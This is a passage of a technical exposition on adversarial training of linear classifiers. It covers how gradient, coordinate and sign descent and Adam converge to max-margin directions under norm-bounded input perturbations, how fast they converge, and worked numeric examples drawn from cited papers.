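| 0 | (2, 1) | 0.559 | 0.417 | 0 |
| 0.1 | (8, 3) | 0.427 | 0.432 | 0.234 |
| 0.2 | (6, 1) | 0.304 | 0.464 | 0.658 |
| 0.25 | (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.500 | 1 |

The robust margin decreases down the table because the attack removes more of it. The attack-norm margin increases as the direction turns towards (1, 0).

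Feng and Paudice work out the KKT conditions in full for ε = 1/4. The solution is ŵ = (4, 0). Its coefficients are a_1 = 16 and a_2 = 0, and the slope is s = (1, 1), which gives 16 · (1/4, 0) = (4, 0). Both examples meet their constraint with equality, but only z_1 contributes to ŵ because a_2 = 0.

Under an attack of radius 0.45, the clean classifier (2, 1) fails on z_1, while (1, 0) classifies both points correctly. Adversarial training leads to (1, 0) at any radius ε from 0.25 up, including 0.45. An even smaller training radius is enough to resist this attack, because on this dataset the attack-norm margin of u(ε) is (5 − 12ε)/(12 − 32ε) for ε up to 1/4, which exceeds 0.45 when ε is larger than 1/6.

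The limit (1, 0) does not mean that the second weight vanishes during training. At ε = 1/4 it grows without bound, like 4 ln ln t, according to Feng and Paudice, while the first weight grows like 4 ln t, and so its share of the direction shrinks to nothing. Slightly above 1/4 it settles at a positive value. With the exponential loss, the attacked z_1 then pulls it down with strength ε − 1/4 and the attacked z_2 pulls it up with strength (1/2 − ε) exp(−w_2/4). The two pulls balance at

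w_2 = 4 ln((1/2 − ε)/(ε − 1/4)),

about 5.5 at ε = 0.3. This value falls to zero at ε = 3/8, and at larger radii the second weight hovers around zero. In all three cases the limiting direction is the same, so one should judge convergence by the ratio of the weights and not by whether a weight has disappeared.

### When the limit is the dual-norm max-margin classifier

For ℓ2 attacks, adversarial training converges to the ℓ2 max-margin classifier at every admissible radius. This agrees with the common summary of these results, that adversarial training converges to the max-margin classifier in the dual of the attack norm. The attack lowers the robust margin of every direction by the same amount, ε‖w‖_2/‖w‖_2 = ε, so the ranking of directions does not change. Adversarial training therefore has the same limit as clean training, with γ(ε) = γ_2 − ε, although the attack can affect the speed of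 convergence. On the running dataset, ℓ2 adversarial training at any admissible radius converges to the direction (2, 1), so it gives no more protection against ℓ∞ attacks than clean training does.

The summary can fail for other attack norms. Li and colleagues give a counterexample with the inputs (10, 1), labelled +1, and (−10, −1), labelled −1, so that both signed examples are (10, 1). Under an ℓ∞ attack, the dual-norm max-margin classifier is (1, 0), with γ_∞ = 10. Clean gradient descent moves along (10, 1). With adversarial training at ε = 0.5, every step after the first adds a positive multiple of (9.5, 0.5), so the direction converges to that of (19, 1), strictly between the max-margin and clean directions. This follows directly from the updates and holds for any constant step size.

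What is true in general follows from a rearrangement of the robust margin:

robust margin = Euclidean margin × (1 − ε / attack-norm margin).

At ε = 0 only the first factor matters. Raising ε shrinks the second factor for every direction, but proportionally less for directions with a larger attack-norm margin. So if a direction has a smaller product and a smaller attack-norm margin than u(ε) at one radius, its product cannot exceed that of that same direction u(ε) at a larger radius. The attack-norm margin of the limit therefore never falls as the training radius rises. It always exceeds ε, because γ(ε) is positive, and it never exceeds γ_q. As ε approaches γ_q these two bounds meet, and the limit approaches a dual-norm max-margin classifier.

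If several classifiers attain γ_q, the Euclidean norm breaks the tie. The robust margin also equals (attack-norm margin − ε) · ‖w‖_p/‖w‖_2, so among these classifiers it is largest for the one with the smallest Euclidean norm at a given dual norm. When z_2 is the only example, all directions with non-negative weights tie, and gradient descent converges to the direction (1, 1).

Under ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, the limit always arrives at a dual-norm max-margin classifier before ε reaches γ_q. This follows from the mixed-norm form. Dividing its objective by λ gives ‖w‖_p + ‖w‖_2/λ. For these two attacks, minimising ‖w‖_p alone under the data constraints is a linear programme, and adding a sufficiently small Euclidean term to a linear programme only selects among its solutions. Since λ(ε) grows without bound, the Euclidean term becomes small enough at some radius below γ_q. How soon depends heavily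 on the data, as these cases for ℓ∞ attacks show:

| Signed examples | Clean limit | Dual-norm max-margin classifier | Radius at which the limit arrives there | γ_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 1/4), (1/2, 1/2) | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| (10, 1) | (10, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 10 |
| One input of 1, 9,999 of 0.01 | weight on all inputs | weight on the first input only | 0.01 | 1 |
| (3, 1), (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 0 | 5/3 |

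When the attack ball is curved, the direction gradient descent converges to may match the dual-norm max-margin classifier only in the limit as ε approaches γ_q. For example, if the only training point is (10, 1) and the attack is ℓ3, this classifier is (100, 1), and gradient descent doesn't converge to its direction for any ε below γ_q.

In the last row of the table, the attack never changes the direction, because clean training already maximises both the Euclidean and the attack-norm margin, and therefore both factors of the robust margin at every admissible ε. This case is an exception to the claim by Li and colleagues that adversarial training changes the limit of gradient descent however small the perturbation. Their claim does hold for their own counterexample.

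The same coincidence weakens their numerical test of the ℓ∞ case. They trained on the signed examples (−0.5, 1), (0.5, 1), (0.75, 1) and (2, 1) at ε = 0.5 for 500,000 iterations, once with an ℓ∞ attack and once with an ℓ1000 attack as a close approximation. The two runs behaved alike and approached the predicted direction, (0, 1), which is also the clean limit and the dual-norm max-margin classifier on these data. The experiment therefore supports convergence and the use of ℓ1000 as a stand-in, but unlike the exact calculation for (10, 1), it cannot distinguish the theorem from the common summary.

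At radii where the limit has not yet arrived, the guarantee that Li and colleagues draw from their theorem is an attack-norm margin of at least ε. The limiting classifier withstands, on the training points, every attack of the size used in training. For ℓ∞ attacks on data with d inputs one can say slightly more. The dual-norm max-margin classifier has a robust margin of at least γ_∞ − ε, and u(ε) must do at least as well. Since ‖w‖_1 is at most √d times ‖w‖_2, the attack-norm margin of u(ε) is at least

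ε + (γ_∞ − ε)/√d.

With 10,000 inputs, the second term is 1% of the remaining distance to γ_∞. In the example with one strong and 9,999 weak inputs and ε = 0.005, this bound is 0.015 and the true margin is 0.029, although γ_∞ is 1. To get a particular attack-norm margin, one should therefore either train at that radius or solve the quadratic programme for u(ε) to check whether a smaller radius is enough.

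## Choosing an optimiser to match the attack

Under ℓ∞ attacks, gradient descent can need a large training radius to reach a dual-norm max-margin classifier, because its steps are measured in the Euclidean norm. Optimisers based on other norms converge to other classifiers. An optimiser whose norm is the dual of the attack norm converges to a dual-norm max-margin classifier at every admissible radius, including zero.

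### Steepest descent in other norms

Let g be the gradient of the loss. Steepest descent in norm ℓ_r takes the step v that minimises g·v + ½‖v‖_r². The step points in the direction that lowers the loss fastest per unit of ℓ_r length, and its length is the dual norm of the gradient. Three cases have simple formulas:

- r = 1 is coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest |g_j|, by −g_j;
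- r = 2 is gradient descent, with step −g;
- r = ∞ is sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount, ‖g‖_1, against the sign of its gradient.

Under ℓ1, a step's length is the sum of the sizes of the changes to each weight, so the best step of a fixed length changes only the weight that reduces the loss fastest. Under ℓ∞, the length is the size of the largest change, so every weight can move by the full amount. If several steps are equally good, Gunasekar and colleagues allow any of them.

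On the running dataset, z_1 = (1/2, 1/4) and z_2 = (1/2, 1/2), both components of the negative gradient of the clean loss are positive, and the first is always larger. Starting from zero, coordinate descent therefore moves along (1, 0) from the first step, and sign descent moves along (1, 1). Gradient descent slowly approaches the direction (2, 1).

### The limit under attack

Tsilivis and colleagues proved the adversarial version for the exponential loss and infinitesimal steps. At any admissible radius and from any starting point, steepest descent in ℓ_r drives

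min_i (z_i·w − ε‖w‖_p) / ‖w‖_r

to its largest possible value, written γ(ε, r) below. For r = 2 this is the robust margin, and the limit is u(ε). For r strictly between 1 and ∞ only one direction attains the maximum, so w converges in direction. For r = 1 and r = ∞ several directions can tie, and then the theorem guarantees the value but doesn't identify the direction.

As with gradient descent, the limit minimises a mixed norm, ‖w‖_r + λ‖w‖_p, subject to z_i·w ≥ 1 for every i, and the KKT conditions give λ = ε/γ(ε, r).

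Under an ℓ∞ attack, the three optimisers have these limits on the running dataset, with the attack-norm margin in brackets:

| Radius ε | Coordinate descent | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) [0.5] | (2, 1) [0.417] | (1, 1) [0.375] |
| 0.1 | (1, 0) [0.5] | (8, 3) [0.432] | (1, 1) [0.375] |
| 0.2 | (1, 0) [0.5] | (6, 1) [0.464] | (1, 1) [0.375] |
| between 0.25 and 0.5 | (1, 0) [0.5] | (1, 0) [0.5] | (1, 0) [0.5] |

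The last column follows from setting the larger weight to 1. For the direction (1, b) with b between 0 and 1, the quantity to maximise is 1/2 + b/4 − ε(1 + b), which rises with b if ε is below 1/4 and falls if ε is above it. Sign descent therefore converges to (1, 1), the same direction as with no attack, when ε is below 1/4, and to (1, 0) when ε is above it, whereas the gradient descent direction changes gradually as ε grows.

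The choice of optimiser matters far more in high dimensions. In the example with one input of 1 and 9,999 inputs of 0.01, clean coordinate descent reaches an attack-norm margin of 1, while gradient descent reaches about 0.02 and sign descent about 0.01.

### Why the margin reaches its maximum

The proof carries the argument for gradient descent with small steps over to other norms. Write F(w) for the worst-case loss summed over examples, and let u attain γ(ε, r) with ‖u‖_r = 1. As before, the negative gradient advances along u by at least the margin times the loss:

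u·(−∇F(w)) ≥ γ(ε, r) F(w).

Since ‖u‖_r = 1, the left side is at most the size of the gradient in the dual norm of ℓ_r. The duality lemma therefore bounds the gradient from below in this dual norm, which determines how fast steepest descent in ℓ_r lowers the loss. So −ln F rises by at least γ(ε, r) per unit of ℓ_r distance travelled. If the weights start at zero and there are n examples, the quantity that steepest descent maximises is at least γ(ε, r) − ln n / ‖w‖_r, and the shortfall vanishes as the weights grow. A nonzero start changes only the constant.

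This argument requires a loss whose minimum lies at infinity. With the squared loss, the weights converge to a finite point that still depends on the early steps. Gunasekar and colleagues give an example with r = 4/3 in which this point changes with the step size and, even with infinitesimal steps, is not the solution with the smallest ℓ_{4/3} norm.

### When the two norms match

If r = p, the quantity that steepest descent maximises is

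min_i z_i·w / ‖w‖_p − ε.

As with gradient descent under ℓ2 attacks, the radius does not affect which direction training converges to. The common summary is therefore correct at every admissible ε when the optimiser matches the attack. But clean training with the same optimiser has the same set of possible limits. Faghri and colleagues conclude that, in clean training, coordinate descent gives the largest margin against ℓ∞ attacks, gradient descent against ℓ2 attacks and sign descent against ℓ1 attacks.

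In tests on synthetic separable data with more inputs than examples, the optimiser matched to each attack type produced the classifier that withstood the largest perturbations of that type. The gaps between optimisers widened as the ratio of inputs to examples grew.

For ℓ∞ attacks, one can therefore leave out the attack and run coordinate descent on the clean data. Tsilivis and colleagues estimate γ_∞ this way, with 100,000 iterations. They found coordinate descent difficult to run at large radii when the attack was included. A likely reason is the kink in ‖w‖_1 at zero, as the running dataset shows.

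Suppose ε lies between 0.4375 and 0.5 and the code sets the slope of |w_j| at zero to 0. Coordinate descent updates w_1 first. After that, the gradient for w_1, divided by the loss, has size 1/2 − ε, which is less than 0.0625. The corresponding size for w_2 is 0.375 when w_2 is zero, because the attack then leaves the second input alone. Once w_2 is positive, the attack reverses the sign of its gradient, and the size is at least ε − 0.375, which is still larger than 1/2 − ε. Coordinate descent therefore keeps choosing w_2, moves it back and forth, and never updates w_1 again.

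The infinitesimal version avoids this problem by using, at a zero weight, the slope between −1 and 1 that makes the gradient smallest. An implementation can do the same by leaving a zero weight unchanged unless the data's pull on it exceeds ε. The problem doesn't arise without an attack.

Coordinate descent also updates only one weight per step, which is slow if the solution uses many inputs. An alternative is to add a penalty to the loss. Faghri and colleagues use an older theorem, which says that the minimiser of the clean loss plus λ‖w‖_p converges in direction to a dual-norm max-margin classifier as λ goes to zero, if that classifier is unique. The penalty then determines the limit, so any optimiser that solves the penalised problem works. In their linear experiments a small λ was enough, whereas for adversarial training they had to search for the right radius.

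### Agreement at the largest radius

Optimisers that do not match the attack reach more similar solutions as ε rises. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that at ε = γ_q every classifier that separates the attack balls is a max-margin solution for every r. No classifier has a positive worst-case product at this radius, so the largest possible value is zero whatever the divisor. They conclude that all algorithms produce the same solutions at this radius.

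That conclusion holds for the optimisation problem, but training can stop at a finite w when ε equals γ_q, as gradient descent does on the pair (3, 1), (1, 2). The agreement is more useful just below γ_q, because the limit of any steepest descent method, including gradient descent, approaches the set of dual-norm max-margin classifiers as ε approaches γ_q from below.

If this set contains several directions, the optimisers can still converge to different ones. With z_2 = (1/2, 1/2) as the only example, gradient descent converges to the direction (1, 1) at every admissible radius. In coordinate descent, the two weights tie at every step, and if it always updates the first, it converges to (1, 0).

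### Changing the parameters instead of the optimiser

Gradient descent can also acquire a preference for small ℓ1 norm if one writes the same linear classifier with different parameters. In a diagonal linear network each weight is a difference of two squares,

w_j = u_j² − v_j²,

and gradient descent updates u and v. The network can represent exactly the same classifiers as before. With infinitesimal steps, the chain rule gives

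dw_j/dt = −4(u_j² + v_j²) g_j,

where g_j is the gradient with respect to w_j. Ordinary gradient descent has no factor in front of g_j beyond the step size. Here a weight that is already large moves faster, so an early lead grows.

To identify the limit, Tsilivis and colleagues apply a theorem by Lyu and Zhu on adversarial training of homogeneous networks, whose output scales as a fixed power of the parameters. If the worst-case loss tends to zero, u and v converge in direction to a KKT point of the problem

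minimise ½(‖u‖_2² + ‖v‖_2²) subject to every worst-case product being at least 1.

For a given w_j, the objective is minimised by setting one of u_j and v_j to zero, which contributes ½|w_j|. The total is then ½‖w‖_1, so the solution has the smallest ℓ1 norm among classifiers that meet the constraints, as with coordinate descent. Under ℓ∞ attacks, it is a dual-norm max-margin classifier at every admissible radius.

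The theorem guarantees only a point that satisfies the first-order (KKT) conditions, and such a point need not be a solution because the problem in u and v is not convex. On the clean running dataset, u = (0, 2) with v = 0 is a KKT point. It gives w = (0, 4), with an attack-norm margin of 0.25, half the maximum. Gradient descent ends there if u_1 and v_1 start at exactly zero, because the factor in front of g_1 then stays zero. Tsilivis and colleagues expect that extending earlier work on clean training would prove convergence to the true solution, but they do not give a proof.

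Initialisation matters even when the optimiser converges to the right classifier. *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, 2026) explains, for a closely related network, that in regression a small starting scale biases gradient descent towards solutions with small ℓ1 norm, while a large scale biases it towards small ℓ2 norm. In classification, the scale mainly affects how soon the ℓ1 bias becomes visible.

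In their simulations, Tsilivis and his co-authors start every parameter at 0.001/√(2d), which is 0.0005 for two inputs. On the clean running dataset, integrating the equations from this start gives a second weight of only about 0.13 when the first reaches 10. If every parameter starts at 1 instead, the second weight is about 4.7 at that point, and the direction is close to gradient descent's usual limit, (2, 1). A small start also makes training slow at first, because the point where all parameters are zero is a saddle point, and the gradient is small near it.

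The architecture can also be chosen to match the attack. Faghri and colleagues show that training a two-layer linear convolutional network by gradient descent on clean data favours classifiers whose Fourier coefficients have a small ℓ1 norm. For almost all separable datasets, under conditions on the step size and convergence, the resulting classifier has the largest possible margin against perturbations whose Fourier coefficients are each bounded in size.

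### Sign descent and Adam

Most practitioners use Adam, which divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If the gradient changes slowly, this ratio is close to +1 or −1, so Adam behaves like sign descent. The recent theorems on this resemblance concern clean training.

*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* gives both the limit and the convergence rates for full-batch training with decaying steps. With steps proportional to t^(−a), the gap between min_i z_i·w / ‖w‖_∞ and its largest possible value shrinks at least as fast as t^(−a/2) for a below 2/3 and t^(−(1−a)) for a between 2/3 and 1. The best guaranteed rate is t^(−1/3) ln t, at a = 2/3, which is much faster than the 1/ln t rate of gradient descent with a fixed step.

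This limit is the right one for ℓ1 attacks and often a poor one for ℓ∞ attacks. On the clean running dataset it is (1, 1), the least robust of the three clean limits under ℓ∞. Someone who replaces gradient descent with Adam to speed up training may therefore lose ℓ∞ robustness. (The newer optimiser Muon, which measures steps in the spectral norm of a weight matrix, gives no third option here. For a single weight vector this norm is the Euclidean norm.)

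Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, show that Adam's limit depends on the step-size schedule. They analyse a continuous-time version with steps proportional to t^α. For linear classifiers there are three ranges:

| Schedule | What Adam maximises on clean data |
|---|---|
| decaying steps, −1 < α < 0 | min_i z_i·w / ‖w‖_∞ |
| constant or slowly growing, 0 ≤ α ≤ 1/2 | the same, if the gradient's direction converges to a vector with no zero entry |
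| faster growth, α > 1/2 | a margin with a weighted Euclidean norm, whose weights depend on the training path |

The first row restates a result from *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026), which assumes that the weights converge in direction. The condition in the second row is restrictive. If no component of the gradient vanishes or keeps changing sign, sign-like steps move all weights by the same amount, so the limit must have weights of equal magnitude, as in (1, 1) but not (1, 0).

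All these results assume that Adam's stability constant is zero. In practice, implementations add a small number, typically 10^(−8), to the denominator to avoid division by zero. Once the gradients fall well below this number, Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum and turns towards the ℓ2 max-margin classifier, though few runs get that far. Gronich and Vardi trained three-layer networks on handwritten digits with the usual constant until the loss reached 10^(−10) or a million steps had passed. Some margins moved towards the ℓ2 pattern late in training, but the schedules kept the same order when ranked by the margin that divides by ‖w‖_∞.

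### What carries over to adversarial training

The theorem of Tsilivis and colleagues covers adversarial training by sign descent with infinitesimal steps. For Adam, part of the answer follows from treating adversarial training as clean training of another model, whose output on z is z·w − ε‖w‖_p instead of z·w. This model's ordinary exponential loss is exactly the worst-case loss of the linear classifier. Doubling w doubles the model's output, so it is homogeneous of the same degree as a linear classifier, and general theorems about homogeneous models can apply to it.

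The result for decaying steps requires a continuously differentiable model. For attack norms strictly between ℓ1 and ℓ∞, the dual norm is smooth everywhere except at w = 0, and the weights move away from 0 as they grow. If the weights converge in direction, Adam should therefore maximise min_i (z_i·w − ε‖w‖_p) / ‖w‖_∞. This is an inference from the theorem for clean training, and Gronich and Vardi do not state it.

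For ℓ∞ attacks the inference fails, because ‖w‖_1 is not differentiable where a weight is zero. The result for constant steps allows such points, but its condition excludes the cases where the attack matters most. On the running dataset at ε = 0.3, sign descent can approach (1, 0) only if the second weight stops growing as fast as the first, which requires the gradient for the second weight to vanish or keep changing sign. Adam therefore probably has the same limit as sign descent here, but this has not been proved.

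### Mini-batches

The theorems so far use the gradient of the whole dataset at each step. Gradient descent keeps its clean limit with small batches and suitable step sizes, but Adam may not. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) studies Adam with one example per step. Adam's denominator then averages the squares of the individual gradients, which can differ greatly from the square of their average.

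The proof covers datasets in which all coordinates of an example have the same magnitude, such as (2, 2, 2, −2) and (3, 3, −3, −3). Each example's gradient is then equally large in every coordinate, so Adam run on one example at a time divides all coordinates by the same number, and its steps become rescaled gradient steps. If the loss tends to zero and the steps decay fast enough, the weights converge to the ℓ2 max-margin classifier, whereas full-batch Adam maximises the margin normalised by ‖w‖_∞. On other data, the limit can differ from both classifiers.

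This proof relies on the inputs' coordinates having equal magnitudes, which is no longer true under an ℓ∞ attack. The attack lowers a coordinate's magnitude by ε where its sign agrees with the weight's and raises it by ε where the signs differ. The theorem for clean data therefore does not determine the limit of one-example Adam under attack, even on these datasets.

Sign descent with mini-batches can fail to separate separable data. In *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*, Li, Tang and Zou (2026) construct two examples whose signed form is (1, −δ) and (−δ, 1), with δ between 0 and 1. The direction (1, 1) separates them. With one example per step, sign descent adds a multiple of (1, −1) for the first example and of (−1, 1) for the second. If w starts at zero, it stays on the line through the origin and (1, −1), where no classifier gets both examples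 right, whatever the step sizes.

This failure carries over to adversarial training. An ℓ∞ attack of radius below δ does not change the sign of any input in these two examples, so sign descent steps in the same directions and stays on the same line. The largest admissible radius is (1 − δ)/2. With δ = 0.3, training at ε = 0.2 never finds a separating classifier, although one exists that withstands any attack of radius below 0.35.

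On clean data, momentum helps because it averages the gradients of successive batches before taking the sign. Baek and colleagues prove that sign descent with momentum close enough to 1 keeps its full-batch limit at any batch size when it cycles through the batches in a fixed order. For randomly shuffled batches and general norms, Li, Tang and Zou guarantee a margin of at least

γ − 2(1 − β)m(m² − 1)R,

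where γ is the full-batch maximum, β the momentum parameter, m the number of batches per epoch and R a bound on the ℓ1 norm of the inputs. The guarantee is very cautious. With ten batches and β = 0.99 it subtracts 19.8R, although γ can never exceed 2R. In their experiment with exactly these settings and r = 2, training nevertheless converged to the max-margin solution.

They also prove that variance reduction restores the exact full-batch limit for any batch size. This method saves the weights at the start of each epoch, then corrects each batch gradient by adding the full gradient minus that batch's gradient, both computed at the saved weights. The guaranteed rate is slower, and each epoch needs an additional pass over the data. Under attack, the gradients at the saved weights would need perturbations computed for those weights. Neither this method nor momentum has a convergence proof yet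 for that setting with kinked norms. For a linear classifier under ℓ∞ attacks, full-batch coordinate descent on clean data avoids both difficulties.

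## How many iterations gradient descent needs

Papers on adversarial training use the term "convergence rate" for three different quantities:

- the worst-case loss after t steps;
- the number of steps until the attack-norm margin reaches a given value, usually the training radius ε;
- the directional error, ‖w/‖w‖_2 − u(ε)‖_2, which for small angles is the angle between w and its limit in radians.

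The loss can be tiny while the directional error is still large. Every direction with a positive robust margin lets the loss go to zero, so a small loss may only mean that the weights have grown long. A bound on the loss does give a bound on the margin, because once the average logistic loss is below (ln 2)/n, the classifier gets every training example right under the worst attack. The main theorems cover these quantities as follows, for a fixed admissible radius unless the table states otherwise:

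| Source | Attack | Worst-case loss | Steps to margin ε | Directional error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues | ℓ2 | ln²t / t | polynomial in 1/(γ_2 − ε) | no bound |
| Li and colleagues | ℓ2 | ln²t / t | no separate bound | 1/ln t; about 1/√T if ε is tuned to the total number of steps T |
| Li and colleagues | ℓ_q | ln²t / t | no separate bound | 1/√(ln t) |
| Feng and Paudice | ℓ∞ | 1/t up to logarithms | no separate bound | ln ln t / ln t |

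### Reaching a margin equal to the radius

Charles and colleagues study ℓ2 attacks with the average logistic loss, inputs of Euclidean length at most 1 and a start at w = 0. The first step has size 1 and later steps have a constant size η. If η is small enough, then

worst-case loss ≤ 1/t + (1/4 + ln²t/(γ_2 − ε)²) / (η(t − 1)).

For convex functions with kinks, general theory guarantees only a rate of 1/√t. The faster rate is possible here because the only kink of ‖w‖_2 is at w = 0, and gradient descent leaves that point on the first step and never returns.

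The proof compares w(t) with the point u ln t/(γ_2 − ε), where u is the Euclidean max-margin direction. At this point, every example's product is at least ln t even under the worst attack, so the loss is at most 1/t. When gradient descent runs on a smooth convex function, its loss after t steps exceeds the loss at any reference point by at most D²/(2ηt), where D is the distance from the starting point to the reference point. The reference point here is ln t/(γ_2 − ε) from the origin, so the bound contains the factor ln²t/(γ_2 − ε)².

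Setting the bound equal to (ln 2)/n shows that about n/(η(γ_2 − ε)²) steps, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for a margin of ε. From this Charles and colleagues conclude that the count grows roughly like the square of 1/(γ_2 − ε). But the largest step size that their theorem allows is

1 / (2ε/(γ_2 − ε) + (1 + ε)²),

which itself shrinks as ε approaches γ_2, so what they prove is closer to the cube. A small change to the proof restores the square. The first step uses unperturbed examples, since at w = 0 no perturbation changes the loss, and it moves w by at least γ_2/2 along u. The weights never move back along u, so their length stays above γ_2/2 and one can replace 2ε/(γ_2 − ε) in the formula by 2ε/γ_2. A step size of 1/6 is then small enough at every admissible radius. Li and colleagues use the same observation in their proof for the exponential loss.

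Charles and colleagues also analyze training on one random example per step. With high probability, the average of the weight vectors so far reaches margin ε after a number of steps that again grows like 1/(γ_2 − ε)³, up to logarithmic factors.

These guarantees cover the worst dataset with a given n and γ_2, so they can be very loose for other datasets. On the running dataset, where γ_2 is 0.559, consider an ℓ2 attack of radius 0.45. With the largest step size it allows, the theorem guarantees a margin of 0.45 only after about 420,000 steps, but the first step takes w to (0.25, 0.1875), which already has a Euclidean margin of 0.55.

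### The Perceptron version

A simpler algorithm shows where the polynomial count comes from. The Perceptron is a classical method that changes w only when it meets a misclassified example, by adding the signed example to w. In the adversarial version of Charles and colleagues, w changes whenever the worst attack would bring the current example to the boundary or across it, that is, when z_i·w ≤ ε‖w‖_2. The update adds the attacked example:

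w ← w + z_i − εw/‖w‖_2

(and just z_i if w = 0). Two facts about each update give the bound.

Each update increases w·u by at least γ_2 − ε, because z_i·u is at least γ_2 and the attack reduces it by at most ε. After T updates, w·u is therefore at least T(γ_2 − ε).

Each update changes the squared length of w by 2(z_i·w − ε‖w‖_2) plus the squared length of the attacked example. Updates happen only when the term in parentheses is zero or negative, and the attacked example has length at most 1 + ε. After T updates, ‖w‖_2 is therefore at most (1 + ε)√T.

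Since w·u cannot exceed ‖w‖_2, we have T(γ_2 − ε) ≤ √T(1 + ε), and hence

T ≤ ((1 + ε)/(γ_2 − ε))².

When the updates stop, every example is more than ε from the boundary. With γ_2 = 1, the bound is 9 updates at ε = 0.5 and 361 at ε = 0.9. These figures only illustrate the formula, because if no input is longer than 1, γ_2 can equal 1 only when all the signed examples are identical, and then one update is enough. For inputs of length up to R, the same proof gives a bound of ((R + ε)/(γ_2 − ε))². With R = 3 and γ_2 = 1, that is 49 updates at ε = 0.5 and 1,521 at ε = 0.9.

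The adversarial Perceptron stops as soon as the margin exceeds ε, so it gets no closer to u after that. Logistic regression continues past this point but behaves similarly until then. The worst-case product of the example nearest the boundary is ‖w‖_2 times the current margin minus ε, with the subtraction done first. While the margin is below ε, this product is negative and the example's coefficient in the gradient is at least 1/2. The steps begin to shrink only after the margin reaches ε.

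### How much slower clean training is

In clean training the steps shrink as soon as w classifies the data correctly, however small the margin. Charles and colleagues show what this can cost with a single example, z = (1, 0), and a start at w = (0, c). Every gradient is a multiple of z, so the second weight stays at c for ever. With the logistic loss and step size 1, the first weight is at most ln(t + 1). A margin of ε requires the first weight to reach εc/√(1 − ε²), so clean gradient descent needs at least

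exp(εc/√(1 − ε²)) − 1

steps. (The exponent printed in their theorem, c/(1 − ε), is too large. With c = 1 and ε = 0.5, clean training reaches the margin at step 2, although the printed bound rules this out before step 8.)

For c = 20 and ε = 0.9, the corrected bound is more than 8 × 10¹⁷ steps. Running adversarial training from the same start, with the same step size and radius 0.9, gives a margin above 0.9 after 24 steps. It helps that the coefficient stays above 1/2, so the first weight grows substantially at each step, and that the attack subtracts a multiple of w at every step, which reduces the second weight from 20 to about 5.3.

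The start at (0, c) is a bad one because it is perpendicular to the max-margin direction. From w = 0, clean training on this example reaches that direction in one step, so the theorem doesn't show that clean training is slow from an ordinary start. On the running dataset, clean training from zero isn't slow if the goal is only a large margin. At time 10³ it is still 6.9° from its limit, but this angle reduces the Euclidean margin by less than 1%.

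A better argument applies when gradient descent starts at zero. Suppose at least two support vectors contribute to the max-margin classifier with unequal coefficients. In the limit, a support vector's coefficient is proportional to exp(−z_i·w), so unequal coefficients mean that the products z_i·w differ by nonzero constants. The smallest product then stays a fixed amount below the average of the products weighted by the coefficients, which is at most γ_2‖w‖_2. Since ‖w‖_2 grows like ln t, the margin falls short of γ_2 by an amount proportional to 1/ln t. Clean gradient descent therefore needs a number of steps exponential in 1/(γ_2 − ε) to reach a margin ε close to γ_2, as Charles and colleagues state in their summary. Adversarial training needs a polynomial number of steps.

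### Updates that only remove errors

The polynomial count also depends on the gradient. Charles and colleagues consider a form of adversarial training that stores every attacked example from every round. After each round, the new classifier can be any w that gets all the original and all the stored examples right. One might expect the stored examples to force a large margin quickly. In the worst case, they do not. For a dataset whose signed examples both equal γ_2v, with v a unit vector, and for any target m ≤ ε, the margin can stay at or below m for

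½ exp(C(d − 1)m²/(γ_2 + m)²)

rounds, where d is the number of inputs and C is a constant that they do not compute.

To see how, put the first coordinate along v and let the classifier of round k be the unit vector

w_k = (m/γ_2, √(1 − m²/γ_2²) v_k),

where v_k is a unit vector in the other d − 1 coordinates. Each w_k has a margin of exactly m. An example that was attacked against an earlier classifier w_j is γ_2v − εw_j, and its product with w_k is m − εw_k·w_j. This is positive whenever w_k·w_j is below m/ε. A stored example therefore rules out only classifiers that point in nearly the same direction as the one it was made to defeat. It is enough for the v_k to be roughly perpendicular to each other, and the number of roughly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d.

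Even without the exponential count, the number of rounds can be large. Choosing the v_k along the coordinate axes, in both directions, gives 2(d − 1) rounds for any positive m. With d = 10,000, the margin can stay arbitrarily close to zero for 19,998 rounds.

This result applies to the worst rule of its kind. A rule that always picked the max-margin classifier would finish in the first round. But the result does show that fitting adversarial examples perfectly doesn't guarantee a good margin, even when training keeps all of them.

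### Experiments on reaching the margin

Charles and colleagues compared clean training with ℓ2 adversarial training at radii 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on two datasets. The first was synthetic, with 50 points per class from circles of radius 1 centred at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), plus the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which make γ_2 equal to 1. Training on this dataset started from (0, 1), a deliberately bad classifier. The second dataset contained measurements of two Iris species, setosa and virginica, which are linearly separable with γ_2 ≈ 1.22. Training on it started from a random classifier. They chose the step size for each radius based on the loss over 500 iterations.

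On both datasets, adversarial training quickly reached a margin of ε and then slowed down, as the theory predicts, because the gradient starts to shrink at that margin. At a given iteration, a larger radius ε generally went with a larger margin, and clean training usually took much longer to reach the same margin. Training on one random example at a time gave very similar results, though the margin was noisier on Iris. The starting point on the synthetic dataset was unfavourable to clean training, but other reasonable starting points reportedly led to similar behaviour.

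### Directional error under ℓ2 attacks

Under ℓ2 attacks the limiting direction is u at every admissible radius, so the attack can affect only the speed. Split w into a part along u and a remainder w_⊥ perpendicular to it. The directional error is then about ‖w_⊥‖_2/‖w‖_2. Li and colleagues prove for the exponential loss that the remainder stays bounded, while the length of w grows at least like

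‖w‖_2 ≥ ln(ηt(γ_2 − ε)² / (n^(1+1/σ) ln²t)) / (γ_2 − ε).

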